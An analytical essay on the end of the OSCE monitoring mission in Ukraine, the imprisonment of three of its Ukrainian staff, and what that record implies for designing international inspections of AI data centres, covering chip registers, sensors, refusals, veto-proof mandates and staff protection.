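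Six months earlier, Russia had ended the OSCE's smaller border mission in the same way, vetoing its extension on 2 September 2021, according to *Russia Kills OSCE's Observer Mission on Russia-Ukraine Border* (Socor, 2021). After that, nobody in the larger mission could safely assume that Russia would always agree to renew it.

The possibility of a veto had probably influenced the mission well before 2022. It had discouraged the states from updating the mandate after the Minsk agreements. Friedrich and Mackiewicz also describe a "temporality trap", in which the mission's managers had little reason to set up a unit to record what staff had learned because the council approved and funded the mission for only a year at a time. Wittkowsky found that, as a result, departing field staff seldom handed over properly to their successors and the mission regularly lost what they knew.

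It is harder to show that fear of the veto softened particular reports. Verjee and Sticher link the silence about blame to Russia's veto, but neither they nor Friedrich and Mackiewicz describe Russia threatening to close the mission over a specific finding. Russia may not have needed to, since officials who expected objections could avoid provoking them. A threat would also have been weak for most of the mission, because Moscow wanted the monitors to stay.

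The invasion removed most of Russia's reasons for wanting the monitors. Russia no longer claimed to be an outsider in a Ukrainian civil war, and there was no ceasefire left to monitor. The international staff had already gone, so Russia's veto of the mission's renewal did not stop any patrols. Renewal would at least have kept a framework for their return and made it harder to treat the staff who remained as former employees of a defunct organisation.

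### Deciding without Russia

The OSCE has an exception to its consensus rule, usually called "consensus minus one". The foreign ministers of its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, adopted it in Prague in January 1992. It allows the other states to act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They can only make political declarations or take other political steps that apply outside that state's territory.

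The ministers were thinking mainly of Yugoslavia, which the other states suspended in July 1992 over the war in Bosnia and which did not return until November 2000. Paul Niland had this precedent in mind in 2018 when he proposed that the OSCE create a mission without Russia.

The rule could have applied to that proposal, since government-controlled Ukraine lay outside Russia's territory, Kyiv could invite the monitors, and sending them could arguably count as a political step. But the rule sets aside only one state's vote, so all the remaining states would still have had to agree, including Belarus, Russia's closest ally.

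The more serious objection was that a vote in Vienna could not force the armed formations in Donetsk to let monitors through their checkpoints. Yugoslavia had accepted international monitors in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina in 1992, but it refused to extend their stay while it remained suspended, and they left in 1993. Russia and the armed formations could likewise have refused to accept a mission created against Russia's will.

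Such a mission would have kept its satellite images and most of its cameras, and it could have named violators without worrying about Russia's next vote. But it would probably have lost its patrols on the far side of the contact line, and therefore the mirror patrols for local truces. Its drones would have been in more danger, because the armed formations could have denied that the Minsk exemption covered the aircraft.

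Before 2022, the access that Russia's consent gave monitors was a strong argument for keeping Russia in, even though that access was poor. By the end of March 2022 the access was gone, so the other states could have excluded Russia with less to lose. But a new mission would have had no ceasefire to monitor and no safe way to reach the front.

### Arrests in Donetsk and Luhansk

Russian and Russian-controlled media ran a campaign against the mission in March and April 2022, according to ZMINA's *Had they detained foreign nationals, there would have been a greater outcry* (2026). Armed men detained Vadym Golda, a security assistant, in Donetsk the day after the mandate expired. They arrested Maksym Petrov, a translator, at his flat in Luhansk on 14 April, and Dmytro Shabanov, another security assistant, at a house in Kadiivka on 15 April, though a lawyer for Petrov's and Shabanov's families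 says the two were arrested on the same day.

The authorities were then holding a fourth employee. Correio da Manhã's *OSCE confirma libertação de um dos seus funcionários ucranianos no leste* reports that Schmid announced that person's release at the end of May. The other three spent long periods without contact with the outside world, and ZMINA cites accounts of physical and psychological violence.

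Russia presented the arrests as part of a wider espionage case. Its ambassador to the OSCE, Alexander Lukashevich, suggested in April that some of the mission's staff might have been spying and said Russia's Investigative Committee was looking into it, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Condemns Intimidation and Detention of OSCE Staff in Donetsk and Luhansk*. The OSCE called the accusations outrageous and demanded the release of its staff.

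The armed formations in Luhansk charged Petrov and Shabanov with treason, on the basis that both were citizens of the self-proclaimed republic, and accused them of passing information to American intelligence. A court there tried them behind closed doors and in September 2022 sentenced each of them to 13 years in prison.

After Golda had waited more than two years for a verdict, a court in Donetsk convicted him of espionage in July 2024 and sentenced him to 14 years. According to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE*, the Russian Prosecutor General's Office claimed that in 2021 he had collected information about industrial sites for a foreign intelligence service it did not name. It said missiles later hit those sites and caused nearly 100 million roubles in damage. The court also confiscated 43 of the mission's armoured vehicles.

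That account does not establish that Golda was a spy. A security assistant had ordinary reasons to know about industrial sites near patrol routes, and a factory's location is seldom secret. Even if a missile hit one of these sites, that would not show where the target data came from. The prosecutors needed to show that Golda had passed something to a foreign service, and nothing in the published summary shows that.

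The treason convictions have another legal problem. In January 2025 the authorities brought them into line with Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code, which punishes Russian citizens for betraying Russia. But when the two men were arrested, Russia regarded Luhansk as a separate state, and it did not claim the region until the end of September 2022, after the court had sentenced the men.

### Where the three men are now

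Both men convicted in Luhansk are now in prisons in Russia. Shabanov arrived in the Omsk region in March 2025. Petrov's transfer to the Chelyabinsk region became known on 31 July, according to *OSCE staff member Maksym Petrov is deported to Russia* (2025) by the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group (ULAG), which represents the families. ULAG says Petrov had suffered torture and a lack of medical care, and that the long journey could endanger his life.

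Golda was in a prison colony in Makiivka, near Donetsk, until the autumn of 2026. He last contacted his relatives on 15 October. They later said he had been sent to a medical prison in the Tambov region, which treats prisoners for tuberculosis, alcoholism and drug addiction, although he had never had any of these. The Kyiv Independent, which reported the transfer in *Russia reportedly transfers detained Ukrainian OSCE staff member to medical correctional facility*, could not immediately verify it.

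| | Vadym Golda | Maksym Petrov | Dmytro Shabanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the mission | Security assistant | Translator | Security assistant |
| Arrested | 1 April 2022 | 14 April 2022 | 15 April 2022 |
| Charge | Espionage | Treason | Treason |
| Sentence | 14 years | 13 years | 13 years |
| Location in late 2026 | Tambov region (reported) | Chelyabinsk region | Omsk region |

Diplomacy has so far failed to free them. In February 2026 the OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, returned from Moscow and said there had been some progress. He hoped for results within weeks, according to Європейська правда's *Генсек ОБСЄ заявив про прогрес в надії звільнення затриманих РФ українців* (2026). In November, Germany, France and Britain jointly demanded their release and said the men were "not bargaining chips". Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, was still asking for their release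 at the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano in December, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha discusses documentation of Russian crimes, return of Ukrainian children* reports. The OSCE says it has no independently verified information about the health of any of the three.

### Why immunity did not protect them

The men should have had functional immunity, which protects the staff of an international organisation from prosecution for what they do in their jobs. It is narrower than a diplomat's immunity, which also covers most private acts. According to the OSCE, functional immunity continues after a person leaves the job and after the mission closes, because otherwise a state could wait for a mission to end and then prosecute its staff for their reports. ZMINA says the three men were still under contract when they were arrested.

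A charge of espionage gave the authorities a way around this protection. Recording a tank while on patrol was official work, but secretly giving its position to a foreign army was not. International organisations normally insist on a say in deciding which of these an employee did, but the courts in Donetsk and Luhansk ignored the OSCE's objections and decided for themselves.

The mission had few legal protections it could enforce. Its 2014 memorandum on immunity was with Ukraine, which did not control the places where the men were arrested. Russia had approved the mission and lent it monitors, but OSCE decisions are political commitments that no OSCE court can enforce. The OSCE has told Russia that the detentions are incompatible with its commitments, according to The Moscow Times' *OSCE Official Gets Jail Term for Spying in Russian-Held Ukraine* (2024). Under its ordinary rules, the OSCE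 cannot adopt a collective penalty without Russia's consent.

In *Speech from Ievgeniia Kapalinka, attorney representing the families of Maksym Petrov* (July 2026), Kapalinka also argues that the men are protected civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which restricts how an occupying power may try people and forbids it to deport them. She cites a European Court of Human Rights finding that Russia controlled these parts of Donetsk and Luhansk well before 2022. If so, Russia is responsible for the arrests even if local armed groups made them. ULAG has taken the case to the UN Human Rights Committee, but the Committee also depends on Russia to carry out its decisions.

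Nationality affected the risks that staff faced. Armed groups abducted eight international monitors in 2014 and released them after about a month. Kapalinka notes that foreign ministers and heads of state had intervened. In 2023 a Russian-backed case against a former international member ended in a 19-year sentence for allegedly giving information to NATO, but the defendant was tried in absentia. The Ukrainian employees lived where they worked, so their accusers could arrest them.

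The mission's Ukrainian interpreters and security assistants ended up in greater danger than its Russian monitors, the usual focus of concern, because one side suspected the Ukrainians of spying and could reach them.

### What the OSCE owed its staff

Wittkowsky, who drew on the experience of Germans lent to the mission, concludes that the mission and some of the governments supplying monitors underestimated their duty of care, the responsibility to protect staff from foreseeable harm. He reports widespread complaints about badly maintained vehicles, poor protective equipment and radios that did not work. Many governments doubted the mission's security management before 2022, and in his view the evacuation proved them right.

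Friedrich and Mackiewicz similarly call the evacuation chaotic, and cite a 2022 Politico investigation by Christopher Miller and Stephanie Liechtenstein whose headline described the withdrawal as "botched".

The problem was partly that nobody clearly had the authority to decide. The internal report found confusion about who was responsible for what. Wittkowsky describes a gap between the mission, the Secretariat and the annually changing Chair, and says the mission's leaders sometimes avoided advice. He wants any future mission to put security first and to settle in advance how these bodies share responsibility. The OSCE told AFP that it had since strengthened its crisis procedures and now ran regular simulation exercises.

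Better planning would probably have helped some of the local staff more than others. The mission could have moved people out of Mariupol or Kharkiv before the shelling began, and removed or destroyed sensitive files everywhere. Employees in Donetsk and Luhansk would have been harder to help. Golda was arrested 36 days after the invasion and Petrov 49 days after it, so they had some time to leave, but the roads that avoided the front led into Russia. The mission would have had to offer them and their families a way out before 24 February, while several governments were moving their own citizens. Some might have chosen to stay in their homes.

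Kapalinka argues that states should make the men's release a condition of any new monitoring mission. She says no government can seriously send its citizens to do a job for which their predecessors are still in prison. Friedrich and Mackiewicz also think the detentions cast doubt on any security guarantee from Russia. A strict condition, however, would let Russia delay a mission by keeping three people in prison. But if states dropped the condition, the next group of interpreters would have to rely on the same promise of immunity. A mission that could not recruit interpreters would have trouble talking to anyone near the front.

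## What the record implies for inspectors of advanced AI

Several groups of researchers want international inspectors to visit the data centres where companies train advanced AI systems, to check that governments and companies are keeping any agreement to limit or supervise that work. The United States and China lead the field, so an AI inspectorate would probably employ citizens of both. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would face much the same suspicion as a Russian monitor at a Ukrainian checkpoint.

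### What the inspectors would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. The draft starts with chips, because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised ones to train an advanced system, and only a few companies make them. Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, quantities and serial numbers, which inspectors could check against the equipment on site.

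Inspectors would also oversee training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. The draft bans most runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leaves those below 10²² unsupervised. A run between the two limits could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing, and either could refuse. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The inspectorate could also ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

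Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect inspectors to check all the hardware when a data centre joins the scheme, return after repairs or when another state demands a visit, and make random spot checks. Inspectors could not examine everything often, since the world already has millions of AI chips. Harack and colleagues also describe separate "assessors", who would judge code, data and models inside tightly controlled facilities. They think nobody could verify rules about data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious work would probably make it possible. Visits alone need less preparation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

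In the treaty draft, the United States and China initially make up the council that appoints the inspectorate's head and sets its budget. Other proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. One, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treats China's membership as an open question.

### What governments have agreed so far

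No multinational inspectorate for advanced AI existed by late November 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and to hold a regular dialogue. Ahead of their next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either country to let the other watch its tests.

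Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention inspections. Three days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety.

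Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system for reporting incidents. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, thought even this channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. Over 30 political leaders have gone further and endorsed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), and China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither position commits Washington or Beijing to opening its data centres.

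### Limits of the comparison

The AI researchers take most of their precedents from nuclear, chemical and missile treaties. Lessons from the OSCE mission apply to AI inspectors only by analogy, and because the two situations differ, some of the mission's problems would be easier for them to solve and others harder.

AI inspectors would not face the mines, darkness and gunfire that delayed the OSCE's monitors and restricted their access. A data centre has a fixed address, a road and a power supply. If inspectors could not get in, someone would probably have decided to keep them out, and they would know whom to ask. The hosts would also be recognised governments and registered companies. A government can fine a company or withdraw its licence, while the OSCE had no comparable power over the armed formations in Donetsk. But an American company does not answer to the Chinese government, so if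 the American government supported the company's refusal, a Chinese inspector would have no more power than an OSCE monitor at a checkpoint.

The United States and China would inspect each other. Russia, by contrast, had almost no OSCE observers on its own territory, so it had little to lose if monitors' access in Ukraine got worse. If either country closed one of its data centres to inspectors, it would have to expect the other to do the same. This would encourage both to keep their sites open, but it could also mean that a dispute over one building ended inspections everywhere. If both governments had something to hide, they might even agree to accept vague reports about each other.

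A leak from an AI inspection could do far more damage. A howitzer's location loses its value as intelligence when the howitzer moves, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model for good. Trade secrets about how a company trained the model could also be worth a great deal to a rival. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the visits, because an inspector using only ordinary human senses would learn little beyond the building's layout, the equipment in it and how that equipment is connected. The greater danger comes from people with access to code, data or weights.

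AI inspectors would also have more trouble recognising a violation. A monitor could identify a tank by looking at it, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while nobody has an equivalent method for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. But an AI treaty could begin with a register of chips, whereas the OSCE mission never received an equivalent list of weapons.

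### Rival nationals or neutral staff

The mission's experience gives some support to mixed teams. Its mixed patrols made false reports difficult, though they did little to prevent leaks.

The treaty draft uses the same principle when it requires both an American and a Chinese signature. If each inspector, working independently, would miss a forbidden method 20 per cent of the time, both would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if each would also wrongly reject 10 per cent of legitimate runs, 19 per cent of legitimate runs would be blocked, because either inspector can stop a run. An inspector acting on his government's orders could reject far more, and that government might gain a lot from delaying a rival's model by a few months.

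Requiring two signatures also provides less protection than it seems to. If the American inspector at an American data centre always approved American runs, only his Chinese colleague could block a violation, and the chance of missing the forbidden method would go back up to 20 per cent. The OSCE barred Ukrainian monitors, and an AI inspectorate could similarly exclude the host's citizens from the decision and pair the rival's inspector with one from a third country. The two would again miss only 4 per cent of violations, assuming the third-country inspector was independent and just as competent. They would still block 19 per cent of legitimate runs, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

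Using only neutral staff would remove the most obvious suspects and the most obvious motive for blocking a competitor, but it would not rule out spies. Former mission staff suspected monitors of other nationalities of informing Moscow too. Neutral inspectors might also fail to reassure anyone. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China their own inspectors because they expect neither to trust the other, and neither country seems likely to rely entirely on a third country's word. Skilled recruits would also be scarce, because so much of the industry is in the two rival countries.

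The best choice of staff probably depends on the task. When inspectors count chips, the main danger is a false count and there is little to steal, so rival nationals are useful. When inspectors work with model weights, the main danger is a leak, so the case for keeping rival nationals away is much stronger. In either case, the inspectorate should choose and dismiss its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments as the OSCE did.

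### Keeping information in compartments

The mission could not withhold from Russia any document it sent to the OSCE's participating States. The treaty draft has a similar weakness. It forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a data centre, and it requires a log of everyone who looks at the training data. But the inspectorate would share information about declared runs with both Washington and Beijing. It could also demand a copy of the finished model, which a thief could then steal without entering the data centre. The draft calls for strong security at the inspectorate but leaves the details for later.

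Restricting access to a file helps because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can open it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87 per cent with 200 people and 10 per cent with ten. The mission restricted access to some of its electronic folders. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep its chip register, inspection plans and material about models in separate compartments, since many staff would need the register but very few would need the material about models.

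Inspection plans need protection even though they contain no trade secrets, because a host with advance warning could hide a violation, as separatists in Donbas allegedly did. Scher and colleagues suggest that a team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but an operator could stop a forbidden run long before then. Keeping the destination secret until the last moment would help, but the inspectorate would also need records of what the chips were doing before the team arrived.

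Keeping information in compartments leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake or a lie, as it did in the mission. An AI inspector who saw only the number of chips in a building would not know that the building used too much electricity for that many chips. Each compartment would need at least two readers from different countries, and a few people would have to see more than one compartment.

Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, a data centre checked by both sides where computers could test whether a run had followed the rules without revealing the code or weights. If it worked, the inspectorate would have much less to leak. The data centre would take years to build, and they warn that any new hardware can bring new vulnerabilities. Hiding the weights from inspectors would also achieve little if one side could tamper with the machine that examined them.

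### Sensors that record their own failures

Data centres would be easier to equip with sensors than the front line in Donbas was. They already have cameras, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors would more likely install their own. These would show whether anyone was removing, adding or altering chips, and the two sides could jointly watch the doors that chips pass through. The treaty draft adds measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which is a large working precedent.

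The host controls the building, so it can switch off any sensor. A realistic aim is to ensure that the inspectorate notices whenever someone does. The mission reported camera failures, and an AI inspectorate could go further by treating every unexplained gap as a reason to visit.

Explaining every gap in the sensor data would be expensive, because sensors also fail by accident. If the sensors at each of 20 sites failed on 1 per cent of days, the inspectorate would have 73 site-days of missing data to explain each year. It could reduce that number by giving each site a second set of sensors with its own power supply, so that a single fault would not stop both sets. It would still need enough staff to check the remaining gaps quickly, because otherwise a host could hide a deliberate failure among the accidental ones.

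The host would also worry about what the sensors collected. A camera pointed at chips might record a technician's screen, and measurements of network traffic might reveal information about a company's customers. Governments will want to examine any foreign device before it goes into a sensitive building, which gives them a chance to learn how to make it give false readings. The inspectorate could bring two identical devices, let the host choose one to take apart, and install the other.

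Even a reliable sensor may not show what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. New methods could weaken that safeguard. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different solution, which two of them explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would make chips that ran existing models well but could not efficiently train new ones. Inspectors would then have less need to monitor what the new chips were doing, though they would still have to track all the older chips.

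Sensors at declared sites also give no information about undeclared ones. A state could point to 20 compliant data centres while training a model at an undeclared one, much as Russia could point to two quiet border checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also visit sites during construction to check for hidden rooms. Any public report should therefore state how much of the country's computing power the inspectorate believes it has found, and how sure it is.

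### The price of a refusal

The OSCE mission publicly reported when it was refused access, but the side responsible faced no consequences. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres, one of which violates the agreement, and inspectors visit five at random each year. They have a 25 per cent chance each year of reaching the offending site. If the host may refuse access to one site a year without consequences, it can save its refusal for that site, and the chance falls to zero. More inspectors would not help, because even if they asked to visit all 20 sites, the host would turn them away from the offending one.

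If a refusal counts as a finding, the host can no longer escape in this way. When the offending site comes up, either the inspectors see the breach or the host's refusal goes on record. The figures for two offending sites are also worth comparing:

| Rule on refusals | One site in breach | Two sites in breach |
|---|---|---|
| The host may not refuse | 25% | 45% |
| One free refusal a year | 0% | 5% |
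| Every refusal counts as a finding | 25% | 45% |

The percentages are the yearly chance that inspectors find at least one breach or record a refusal that hides one. They assume that inspectors always recognise a breach when they see it, which is optimistic. If sites are drawn afresh each year and the same single site remains in breach, the chance under the last rule rises to 58 per cent over three years and 76 per cent over five.

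Innocent countries with secrets to protect would also come under suspicion. A government might bar inspectors from a data centre because its intelligence service uses it, and that site would have the same 25 per cent chance of being selected each year. In a group of 100 countries with 20 sites each, suppose that ten are hiding a breach at one site, and that 18 of the other 90 have one secret site they would refuse to open. In an average year, the guilty countries would refuse 2.5 inspections and the innocent ones 4.5, so only 36 per cent of refusals would conceal a breach. If all 90 innocent countries had a secret site, the figure would be 10 per cent, which is the same as the share of all countries hiding a breach, so a refusal would provide no evidence of guilt.

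A host may refuse an inspection for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. An AI inspectorate should therefore investigate a refusal further before calling it a violation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests doing this by limiting inspectors to a few randomly chosen chips or racks. The host could cover everything else in the room.

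If the host refused that too, the penalty could be switching off the chips. The treaty draft requires operators to power down hardware when the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance about its use, and inspectors or sensors then confirm that it stays off. This rule suits refusals well because it gives a cheating host a reason to allow access. An innocent host that refused would lose the use of a building without being declared guilty. That loss could still be very large, since a hospital or bank might be relying on those chips.

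Scher and colleagues would also allow sensitive sites to have fewer visits by foreigners and more automatic monitoring. This is sensible, but a cheating host would try to put its forbidden work at a site given this treatment. If the lighter checks found a breach only 40 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of finding one in the original example would fall from 25 to 10 per cent. The inspectorate could limit the number of such sites and check them more often.

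The mission's experience also suggests, by analogy, that an inspection agreement should set a time after which a delay counts as a refusal. Guards in Donbas delayed patrols without refusing them, and a data-centre manager could do the same to inspectors with a safety briefing or a broken lift. Inspectors should choose sites at random and publish every attempted visit, because an inspectorate that gave up on a difficult site, as the mission sometimes did, would make its host look more co-operative.

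Publishing refusals could also encourage bad-faith requests. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse the right to demand a special visit by asking to see a building for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If the host said no, that state would have an official refusal to publicise. Limiting the number of requests would help, as would requiring the state to show the inspectorate some evidence first. Intelligence agencies might be reluctant to share evidence that could reveal how they obtained it.

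### A mandate that one state cannot end alone

Russia ended the OSCE mission by declining to renew it. An AI agreement that needed annual renewal would have the same weakness, and if the United States and China both had to consent, either could end it. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing each year, independently of the other, the agreement would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would continue until the danger has passed, without renewal votes.

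But their draft gives both countries a veto over much else. The council adopts the budget by consensus and must approve challenge inspections, the special visits to sites under suspicion. Because the council has only two members, the United States could block a challenge inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. Each could also veto the inspectorate's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off its own chips. In practice, the power-down rule might then apply only to smaller countries. Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because no agreement could work without the two leading powers, the same reason the OSCE accepted Russia's veto.

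The inspectorate would be better protected if visits and power-downs went ahead unless every council member voted to stop them, and if its budget ran for several years at a time. The OSCE's other solution, deciding without the offending state, would work badly in a council of two because the accuser would decide alone. For that solution to work, the council would need several more members, including some that both Washington and Beijing trusted.

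A strong mandate might keep all the important countries from joining the inspectorate. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the United States would object too. Governments may be more willing to join an agreement that is easier to leave, and a weaker inspectorate that both powers accept could still find violations that would otherwise go undetected.

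Even under permanent legal terms, a government determined to leave an AI agreement could lock its data centres, just as the armed formations could close their checkpoints whatever the OSCE decided. The agreement could slow such an exit and make it more visible by requiring a year's notice, during which inspections would continue and the other members could prepare. The treaty draft also lets the council limit yearly chip production, so that no state could build up a large stock of chips and then leave. The other members could monitor that limit and would know what the departing state owned.

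### Protecting locally hired staff

An AI inspectorate would need interpreters, drivers, electricians and technicians in every country it visited, and hiring them locally would be cheapest. But three of the mission's Ukrainian employees were imprisoned, which shows the danger of hiring local staff without protecting them. A local technician who had worked beside foreign inspectors in a data centre would be easy to accuse of espionage, particularly if a model had leaked.

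Unlike the OSCE mission, an AI inspectorate could wait to start work until each host had accepted immunity for current and former local staff and agreed that an outside panel would decide whether an accusation concerned their official work. Keeping local employees away from code and weights would protect the companies and make a false accusation less believable. The inspectorate should keep as few personal records as possible in the host country and have an evacuation plan that covers employees' families. Bringing interpreters from abroad would avoid much of the danger, but it would cost more and sacrifice some local knowledge.

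Legal immunity would not stop a government from arresting staff if it was willing to break its promise. The agreement could treat the arrest of a staff member as a refusal of access, with the same consequences for the host's chips. This would work better than suspending inspections, which might be what the host wanted. It would give staff little protection in a country with few chips to lose, and it could not guarantee the release of anyone arrested.

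Employees of the AI companies would need protection too. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers to reveal hidden chips and research, and their draft provides protected channels for reporting. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because when the stakes are high, a state can give secret work only to loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. An engineer who spoke to inspectors anyway would have no diplomatic passport and would still live in the country he had informed on.
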